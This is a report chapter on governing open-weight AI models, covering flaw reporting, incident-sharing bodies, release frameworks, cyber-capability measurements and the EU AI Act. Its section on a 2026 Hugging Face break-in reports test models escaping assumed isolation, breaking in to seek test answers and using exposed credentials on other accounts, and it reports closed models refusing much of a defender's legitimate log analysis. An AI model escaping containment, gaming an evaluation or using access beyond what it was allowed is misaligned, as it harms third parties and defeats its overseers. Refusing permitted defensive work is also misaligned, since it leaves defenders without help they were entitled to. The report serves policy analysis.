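A guard model or a safety test can cover only the problems that its makers know about. Suppose the health line's nurse notices that the system sometimes gives an adult dose when a parent mentions a child's weight but not age. She asks the original Qwen model the same question, and it makes the same mistake. Other companies that use Qwen for medical advice probably have this problem too, but she doesn't know who they are.

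### How a report should travel

In a good system, her discovery would go through five steps:

1. The nurse writes down the question, the answer and the exact version of the model, and leaves out anything that could identify the caller.
2. A body that both she and the developers trust receives the report and tries to reproduce the mistake. It also checks whether anyone has reported it before and how much harm it could do.
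3. The body tells Alibaba, the companies that use the model, and the developers of other models that might make the same mistake.
4. Alibaba trains a corrected version. Until it is ready, companies use a stopgap, such as a rule that the system must ask for the child's age before giving any dose.
5. The body publishes the lesson, ideally with a test that other companies can run on their own systems.

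There was little sharing of AI incident and flaw reports in March 2025, when Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarized a proposal they had written with 32 other experts. Outside researchers who test AI systems lack legal protection, and many don't report the flaws they find. Others tell only one developer, not the other companies affected. The proposal includes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal wording that developers can adopt to protect researchers who act in good faith, and rewards for people who find flaws. It also calls for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone it concerns.

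Legal protection is probably less important for open-weight models, because a researcher can run them on her own machine and has no account that the developer could close. But the coordination center would be more useful, because an open model's developer can't reach most of the people who use it.

### Copies that nobody can count

Alibaba can't correct the copies of Qwen that people have already downloaded, and it doesn't know who holds them. Someone would also have to test each altered version on the hub to learn whether it still has the flaw.

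Suppose 1,000 companies use a faulty model, 60% of them hear about the problem, and half of those install the corrected version within a month. That leaves 700 companies with the faulty model. Even if every company that heard about the problem installed the corrected version, 400 would still have the faulty one.

Publishing the warning widely would reach more of the companies. This is nearly harmless for a dosing mistake, since hardly anyone has a reason to trick a health line into giving a child the wrong dose. But if the flaw is a prompt that defeats the system's instructions, a public warning would help attackers while 700 companies were still exposed. A private warning can go only to companies that someone can identify, and it may not stay secret for long if hundreds of them receive it.

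Open-source software has had a similar problem for decades, because its maintainers rarely know everyone who runs their code. Usually the finder of a flaw tells the maintainers privately, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until a fix is ready, and the maintainers then announce both together. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that this secrecy now protects users less. AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so maintainers have to release fixes faster.

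That advice is harder to follow with models, because every adopter has to repeat its own fine-tuning and tests. A good warning should therefore include a stopgap outside the model, like the rule about asking for the child's age, which adopters can install much more quickly.

### Four ways to organize reporting

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It identifies seven choices designers must make, such as who sends reports, who receives them and whether reporters stay anonymous. The table compares four systems on some of these choices.

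| System | Who may report | Who sees the report | Protection for the reporter | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation's confidential reporting | Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers | NASA, then everyone once NASA has removed the names | Anonymity and immunity from many penalties | NASA can only warn, but the regulator can change the rules |
| Software vulnerability disclosure | Anyone | The maintainers, then everyone once a fix is ready | Whatever the maintainers promise | Maintainers can fix the code, but users have to install the fix |
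| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | A confidentiality agreement | Each member can change its own models |
| SAFE (proposed) | Participating organizations | The exchange and those affected, then everyone in a version without names | Confidential handling, but no immunity | Recommendations only |

The aviation reporting system depends on people admitting their own mistakes. A pilot who misheard an instruction and flew at the wrong altitude may be the only person who knows why it happened, but she could lose her license for the mistake. The commentary site TinyFish credits the system's more than one million reports to three protections. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, holds the data, the law gives people who report immunity from punishment, and staff remove names before reports enter the database. The immunity has exceptions, including crimes.

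In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. With closed models, a member that hears about a new attack can protect all its customers the same day. But members share the information with each other, so the health line would benefit only if one of them passed it on.

The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the exchange would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn the organizations affected and look for recurring failures. It would then publish recommendations, possibly with tests and detection rules that other companies could use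 directly. The same process would apply to open and closed systems.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps with AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the proposal would give a company 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report.

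The draft cites the aviation system as a precedent, but TinyFish objects that SAFE has none of the protections that make pilots willing to report. Better drafting alone wouldn't answer this strong objection. The US aviation regulator can promise pilots immunity because it is the body that would otherwise punish them. An industry alliance can't make that promise for regulators or courts. A company that expects a lawsuit may therefore send the exchange a report its lawyers have made as vague as possible.

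SAFE would also be a burden for the health line. The records it calls for include prompts, which here are callers' medical questions. The same five people who keep the service running would have to remove the private details and write the report within four business days. Because SAFE is mainly about security, an ordinary dosing mistake might not count as an incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

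Both companies involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face have published accounts of it, so it is a useful case for judging these designs. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It had turned off certain safeguards for the test and believed the models couldn't reach the open internet. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

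Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models. An altered model could have spread the damage to the systems of anyone who downloaded it.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate strange behavior in the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the models had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

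SAFE's deadlines would have made little difference here. Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in in the same week, and OpenAI announced it a day after finding the connection. A shared exchange might have connected the two investigations sooner, but OpenAI would first have had to recognize that it had something to report. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. Reports of near misses would be most useful at that stage, before anyone outside the company has been harmed, but that is also when companies have the least reason to share them.

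Other parts of the reporting process worked well. After its models exploited a flaw in a piece of software, OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker and worked with the maker on a fix. OpenAI also found that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and began notifying the owners of those services.

The incident became famous mainly because closed models refused to help investigate it. Hugging Face had asked them to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and said they had refused "a large part of that work". GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines, finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

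The consultancy noze, which sells a product for controlling AI systems, calls Hugging Face's experience the first publicly documented case in which a closed model's restrictions harmed a defender during a real incident. The case is a good reason for companies to choose a backup model before they need one. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often safeguards block defenders or how many attackers they stop. Hugging Face wrote that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

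The break-in is also weak evidence about whether open models make attacks more likely. When Hugging Face first described it, the company didn't know whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or bypassed the safeguards of a closed one. The models turned out to belong to a closed developer that had turned off safeguards for its own test. Stricter rules on releasing weights would not have prevented the attack.

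OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. If such programs approve people quickly, closed developers can avoid many wrongful refusals without dropping their safeguards for everyone else. The programs would be less useful to a company that doesn't want to send stolen credentials to an outside service during an attack.

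Smaller companies may find it hard to copy Hugging Face's solution because Hugging Face has more computers and AI experts than most victims. One reader asked in the comments whether a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, the size the health line uses, would be good enough for such an investigation. Another replied that GLM-5.2 can run on four Sparks, small desktop computers that NVIDIA makes for AI. Even if it can, the health line would need someone who knew what to ask the model and could tell when its answer was wrong.

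### Akrites and software without a maintainer

A body that receives reports also needs enough people to read them. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes how AI has overwhelmed the people who maintain open-source software. In January 2026, the lead developer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws because he was getting so many bad reports written by AI. AI models then became much better at finding real flaws, so the reports improved but the workload grew.

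In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security messages a month and now gets roughly 70.

Akrites is an attempt to put a shared team between the people who find flaws and the maintainers who fix them. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 25 June with companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and JPMorganChase. The team is supposed to check reports, combine duplicates and work out fixes confidentially with maintainers, so that each maintainer hears from one reliable partner instead of dozens of strangers. Each member lends the project one to ten engineers.

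If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and publish the fix itself. The health line could benefit without its staff knowing, because its telephone software and web server probably depend on small packages that somebody wrote years ago and then abandoned.

Some developers worry about how far this power extends. One had heard that Akrites would declare itself the maintainer of any project that didn't fix its software fast enough. Wheeler (2026) answered in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* by quoting the launch announcement, which promises that fixes will go back to each project on its maintainers' terms. This should reassure anyone still working on a project. But the announcement doesn't define an active maintainer, so it is unclear whether a volunteer who answers email once a month counts as one.

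Akrites covers software packages, and its approach would be much harder to apply to models. A skilled outsider can often repair an abandoned program by changing a few lines. Repairing an abandoned model would mean retraining it, usually without the original data, and then showing that the new version hadn't become worse at something else.

Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of Akrites, says in Poireault's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026) that it had received thousands of reports by mid-August, and he estimated that 30% were duplicates. The team had a first draft of its tools, which use language models to spot duplicates and write fixes, and planned to start accepting automated reports in September. It also intends to release the finished platform for anyone to use, so a group wanting to collect reports about AI models could build on it.

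Such a group might want to count duplicates before combining them. A second report of the same software bug adds little, but if forty companies report the same dosing mistake, the group learns that the mistake is common and which wordings cause it.

The number of reports received is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is. Endor Labs, a security company and founding member of Akrites, said at the launch that fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months had been fixed. JPMorganChase wants Akrites to judge its success by how many systems have installed a fix, not by how many fixes it has published. This would be a good measure for open models too, but nobody can calculate it without knowing who has copies of the model.

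SAFE has delivered less. Its draft came out on 4 August 2026, and in early September the Open Secure AI Alliance still listed it as a request for comments. Even when finished, the exchange might not accept the nurse's report about adult doses. Her best option is to write to Alibaba and describe the mistake on the model's Hugging Face page, where other adopters may see it if they check.

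## Deciding what to release and what to host

Nobody can recall released weights, so a developer has to find any dangerous ability, such as skill at planning cyberattacks, before publishing the weights. A developer who waits can still release the model later.

### From test results to a decision

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, describes how a developer could decide. It covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach those of the best models available, so most of the millions on Hugging Face fall outside it. The decision has roughly five steps:

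1. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons.
2. It retrains a copy the way an attacker might, to remove the refusals and bring out those abilities, and tests that too.
3. It estimates the marginal risk by comparing the retrained copy with models and tools that people can already get.
4. It compares the result with a threshold for unacceptable risk.
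5. It chooses a full release, a delayed one, access for a limited group, or no release.

The second step matters because attackers can use modified versions of the model. The Framework distinguishes four kinds of users, from ordinary people who rely on published tricks to groups with as much money and skill as a developer. If one professional team removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without repeating that work.

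The choice of comparison can change the estimate of marginal risk. Suppose a new model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks as released and 55 after malicious retraining, while the best open-weight model already available completes 45 as released and 50 after the same retraining. The new model completes five fewer tasks as released, but its release lets an attacker who can retrain either model complete five more. A closed model might complete 80, but its developer can watch for misuse and close accounts, so the new model should be compared with what an attacker could get the closed model to do before losing access.

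Marginal risk also works badly as the only rule. If each new model may complete five more tasks than the best one already available, ten releases could raise the total from 50 to 100 without anyone breaking the rule. The Framework warns that small increases can add up and asks developers to review the trend periodically. A fixed upper limit would give stronger protection.

Under the Framework, developers should set the threshold by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could get out of it, and how well society could withstand the harm. An open model should cross the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody can monitor it or cut off access. But the Framework leaves the weighing to developers' judgment, so two careful developers could reach different decisions from the same test results.

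*Beyond the Binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found no common standard for release decisions in mid-2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed Opus 4 model might be risky in the hands of weapons makers, while DeepSeek had released an open-weight model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those scores are weak evidence that DeepSeek's model was dangerous, since general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, but the release does show that one company's caution does little to constrain another.

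The Framework sorts release decisions into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards, and the developer releases the weights to everyone. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or restricts who can use it. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a released model is later found to belong in the red zone, only outside defenses are left.

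*Beyond the Binary* suggests limiting access to models the way medical archives such as the UK Biobank do, by giving sensitive data only to approved researchers. This can work for a small group. If each approved person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, a group of 100 has about a 10% chance of at least one leak, but a group of 10,000 is almost certain to have one. Researchers can instead use the model on the developer's machines without receiving a copy, though someone then has to pay for the machines and the vetting.

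These steps address mass harm rather than mistakes in everyday use, so a model in the green zone can still tell the health line's callers the wrong dose.

### Developers that follow similar steps

OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss in 2025, including the malicious retraining, and delayed the release for more safety work. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI approved the model partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including its own GPT-5, released two days later.

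Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, has described its procedure more fully. Before releasing its Inkling models, it tested them for weapons knowledge, hacking and other misuse, with prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organizations then looked for different problems. For example, FAR.AI tested for weapons knowledge and hacking, while Handshake AI examined how Inkling responded to vulnerable users. Finally, the company trained copies of the models to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open-weight models.

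Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. The post summarizes the test results without giving scores, but outsiders can now run their own tests on the weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company first offered only a preview of the smaller version and planned to release its weights after testing. The company also acknowledges that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next.

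It recommends hosted fine-tuning as one stage, in which customers retrain a model that stays on the provider's machines. The provider can still monitor use and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favor this option. The health line could adapt a model this way, but it would have to send its training examples to another company.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Selected security partners tried it first, and Z.ai then widened access through its own service. It published the weights on 28 August.

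*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI wrote the Framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral observer, but most developers have not gone as far as a public delay. Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights.

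Other developers have published less, as the Future of Life Institute's grades for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral show. Meta had a safety framework when it released Llama 4 in 2025 but, according to *Beyond the Binary*, did not publish an assessment of the model against that framework.

### How far open models trail at hacking

Any estimate of marginal risk depends on what attackers can already get. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published its first measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

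AISI used two kinds of tests. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The second kind was a simulated break-in. The best-documented example is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table shows the results for two leading open models, with the prices of the closed models for comparison.

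| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on short tasks | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on the simulated network | As far as Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full network run | $46, against $85 for Opus | $1.19, against $85 for Opus |
| Cost per short task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

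At these prices, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model on the network about 70 times for the cost of one run with Opus. Cheap runs let an attacker try many targets, but they don't make the model 70 times as dangerous, because repeated attempts may all fail at the same step. The models' safeguards hardly affected the tests. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again.

The short tasks are stronger evidence than the simulated networks, because AISI has only a few networks and they lack the people and software that would defend a real company. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, but AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The true gap may be slightly smaller than the estimate, because AISI didn't tune the open models for the tests. The costs are based on advertised prices. None of the results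 apply to biology or other dangers.

The gap of 4 to 7 months measures how old the closed models were when open models caught up with them, not how long open models will take to match today's best. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those advances. If the same gap applied, open models of similar ability would have appeared between August and November.

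Aspen Digital reports that AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July, better than GLM-5.2 but well below the latest closed models. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 at finding software flaws in August, just ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8. GLM-5.3 was still worse than the leading closed models at turning flaws into working attacks, although it scored 54.4 on one such test, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

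### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. Defenders with early access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview from April 2026.

The project found flaws much faster than people could fix them. In more than 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, of which 1,587 proved to be real and serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported roughly 530 of these to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. At that pace, fixing all 530 would take most of a year, which is longer than the gap AISI measured. The pace may have improved since, but Anthropic still had more than 1,000 other serious flaws to report.

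According to Aspen Digital, attackers now begin exploiting a newly disclosed flaw in under a day on average, while organizations take a median of 43 days to fully resolve flaws that attackers are known to use. A longer gap would help the health line only if its software suppliers fixed their products and its one engineer installed the fixes. Aspen Digital therefore wants the US government to give defenders tools, training and help checking results, and to spend less effort restricting models.

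A release delay gives defenders more time to prepare only if no other open model has the same ability. Z.ai's two-week delay was probably useful for testing the model, but it gave defenders little time to repair anything.

### What a model hub can control

Once a developer decides to publish a model, the hub can still affect how easily people find and download it. The hub can scan the files for threats, remove them, or require people to fill out a form before downloading them.

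A download form can require an account, acceptance of the terms or the developer's approval. This discourages casual misuse and leaves a record of who downloaded the original. But one approved user can upload the weights elsewhere, and people who download that copy never see the form.

A takedown doesn't affect existing copies either. It may still help against models whose refusals someone has removed, because users who can't alter a model themselves have to find one that someone else has altered. But a skilled attacker can keep a private copy or make a new one.

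Scanning a model's files for hidden code protects the people who download it, but not the people they might harm with it. A scanner can't detect whether the model can explain how to make a weapon, so someone has to test for that by asking the model questions.

There is little evidence on how much forms and takedowns reduce misuse. It would help to know how quickly copies reappear after a takedown and how many people still download them. A hub could also test its most popular altered models with a standard set of dangerous requests and publish the results, so that adopters such as the health line could see which copies no longer refuse them.

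The hub's owner decides how strictly to apply such measures. In September, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that NVIDIA had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. He promised that the hub would support models from every developer and wouldn't require NVIDIA's hardware. That promise should reassure adopters, but the acquisition means that NVIDIA's commercial decisions could affect the main place where people share open models.

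### Licences and their limits

A licence can forbid uses that the hub hosting a model can't detect. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese researchers used them for military purposes. Violations are hard to discover when the model runs on someone else's computer, and the developer may have no practical way to sue.

The restrictions also tend to disappear as people adapt and share models. The Framework cites research showing that uploaders don't reliably keep them on altered versions. The health line could download a version without them and never learn that the original developer had forbidden medical use.

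Licences work better on large companies, which have lawyers and something to lose. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) explains that GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review only from organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. These few companies could bring the model to millions of users, and they would probably comply. The health line is exempt from the review, and a criminal would ignore the licence.

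### The 2026 dispute over open release

The arguments over release became unusually public in July 2026, after Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of leading American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's debut prompted an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) counted 25 signatories on 24 July, the first day. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

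Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the letter and lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August. The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find more problems than one company can. They also argue that if everyone depends on a few closed models, one failure or refusal can affect everyone. The closed models' refusals after the July break-in at Hugging Face support at least this last argument.

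Krikorian, whose employer Mozilla signed the letter, adds that cutting off access affects only a laboratory's own customers. Most developers of the strongest open models are outside the US government's reach. If one American company withholds a model that is no better than those already available, it doesn't hinder attackers but does prevent honest users from inspecting and adapting the model.

For some of those users, privacy is essential. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes a dissident who plans a protest with a model on her own laptop. If she used a closed model, its developer could read her questions, and a government could demand them. He admits that the small models people can run on phones aren't yet powerful enough to run the assistants activists need.

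The case for caution is strongest for the first model with a new dangerous ability. Krikorian's point about customers depends on attackers having an alternative. If only one closed model can provide real help with a biological weapon, an attacker has to become that developer's customer, steal the weights or go without. The developer's power to refuse requests and close accounts is then valuable, and the developer would permanently lose it by publishing the weights.

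Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense could take years to develop and distribute. A software company, by contrast, can send out a fix once it has one. Amodei opposes a general ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and admits that the tests would have to be global to work.

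Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make either argument wrong.

### The facts on which they differ

The most important disagreement is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may differ by field. In software, GLM-5.2 has already helped a victim investigate a real attack, but the slow repairs after Project Glasswing suggest that finding flaws faster isn't enough to put defenders ahead. In biology, Amodei gives a plausible reason to expect the opposite of what the letter predicts, but his view is also a prediction.

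They also differ on how much a closed developer's controls reduce harm. Krikorian doubts that these controls do much. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* favors open release but accepts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's access limits and filters measurably lower several risks. Neither side has shown how many serious attackers give up when a closed model refuses them and how many switch to an open one. The number who give up would probably fall as open models improved.

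It is easier to measure how soon another developer will release an equally dangerous model. If AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is right, withholding a model has only a temporary effect if others keep publishing, but that delay could still prevent harm if defenders used it well. There is no equally good public estimate for biology, where the decision matters more.

Finally, they differ on how much evidence should justify holding a model back. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The developer of a closed model can wait for the first harm and then respond, but an open model's weights are already public by then. Amodei would test for the danger before release, although a test can miss an ability or exaggerate its importance.

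A 2025 essay in AI Frontiers proposed a compromise that would allow open release by default but require, if necessary, outside tests and a written explanation of each release decision. The essay justified this partly by arguing that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The advances of April 2026 made that argument out of date for hacking. Outside tests would still be useful because they would produce some of the evidence that both sides lack.

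## How the law divides duties between developers and adopters

A legal duty to prevent harm works best when it falls on whoever can prevent it most easily. With an open-weight model, that party can change on the day of release, because the developer can no longer correct every copy. A law that puts every duty on developers doesn't cover problems that arise after release, but many adopters won't have the staff to comply if the duties fall on them instead.

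The European Union's AI Act divides duties between developers and adopters in unusual detail. It has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for finished systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing.

### What the EU requires of developers

Under the EU's AI Act, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this as the typical amount of training for a model with one billion weights. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion, so it is almost certainly covered. Alibaba has duties even though it is based in China, because people in the EU can download the model. Hugging Face does not take on those duties by storing the file. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025),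 the developer that uploads a model remains its "provider", the Act's term for the responsible party.

The duties depend on the model's capability and how the developer releases it. The table combines the FAQ with the current legal text in the European Commission's *Article 53*.

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary free, open-weight model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
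| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Systemic risk here means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and can also designate models below that threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, a model with 27 billion weights would exceed the threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens, so Qwen3.8-27B probably falls below it.

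Under the open-source exemption, Alibaba doesn't have to give adopters what the health line needs most, a document explaining what the model can and can't do. Alibaba's low score in Stanford's transparency index casts doubt on lawmakers' reason for the exemption, that a model with public weights is already transparent. To qualify, a developer must still publish basic information about the model's abilities and limitations. The health line can also read the public summary of training content, though it may be too general to show how much the model learned about newborns.

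To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it without paying; publishing the weights isn't enough. The guidelines rule out licences that restrict companies above a certain number of users, but allow proportionate restrictions for safety. The security review that GLM-5.3's licence requires of very large companies could be read as either kind of restriction.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents and access to models, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24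 August.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. That is a small team for the whole industry, although it can download and test open-weight models without permission. The AI Office can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but for an open-weight model this would stop only the official downloads.

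### When an adopter becomes the developer

The Commission treats an adopter that modifies a model as the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change qualifies if it used more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

The health line is far below this threshold. Suppose Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-27B on 30 trillion tokens, which would take about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold would be a third of that, or 1.6 × 10²⁴. If the health line trains the model three times over on 3,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it uses about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a two-millionth of the threshold. An adopter that can't find or estimate the original figure may instead use a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The health line would be far below these too.

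An adopter that crosses the threshold normally has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the adopter must also assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. Someone who uses a little fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals and uploads the result will almost never count as the provider of the altered model. Changes that make a model more capable can also be cheap. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than training with five times the computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than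 1% as much as the original training.

The Commission could still apply its broader test to a dangerous change that used little computation, but it expects few modifiers to become providers. Other parts of the Act apply regardless of how much computation is used. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, amendments from July 2026 prohibit using AI systems to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

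### The health line as a high-risk system

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes four roles in the supply chain: developing a model, fine-tuning it, integrating it into a system and deploying that system. The five people at the health line do all of these except develop the model. If they worked in Ireland, they would not have the duties of a model provider but could still be the provider of a high-risk system.

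The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage. The health line's system decides which callers need the nurse, so it could well qualify. The company would then have to manage the system's risks, check the data it used, keep records, test the system's accuracy, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. The July amendments postponed most high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under product laws such as those on medical devices. Small companies get simpler paperwork and lower penalties, but White & Case notes that many of the substantive requirements remain.

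Interactive AI systems already have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, a duty that took effect in August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The health line can comply with one sentence at the start of each call.

The high-risk rules also restore some of the help that the open-source exemption takes away. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and assistance the provider needs to comply. Makers of free, open-source tools don't have to make such an agreement, so the health line couldn't demand one from the makers of its test software. But this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models, so Alibaba would have to agree to terms even though it gives Qwen away.

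It is hard to see how this would work for a downloaded file. Alibaba has no contract with the health line and doesn't know it exists. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, sees a similar difficulty with the web services that AI agents call while running, since the services' operators may not know they have become part of a high-risk system. A company that rents Qwen from a hosting firm can at least sign an agreement with that firm, but the host may know little about how Alibaba trained the model.

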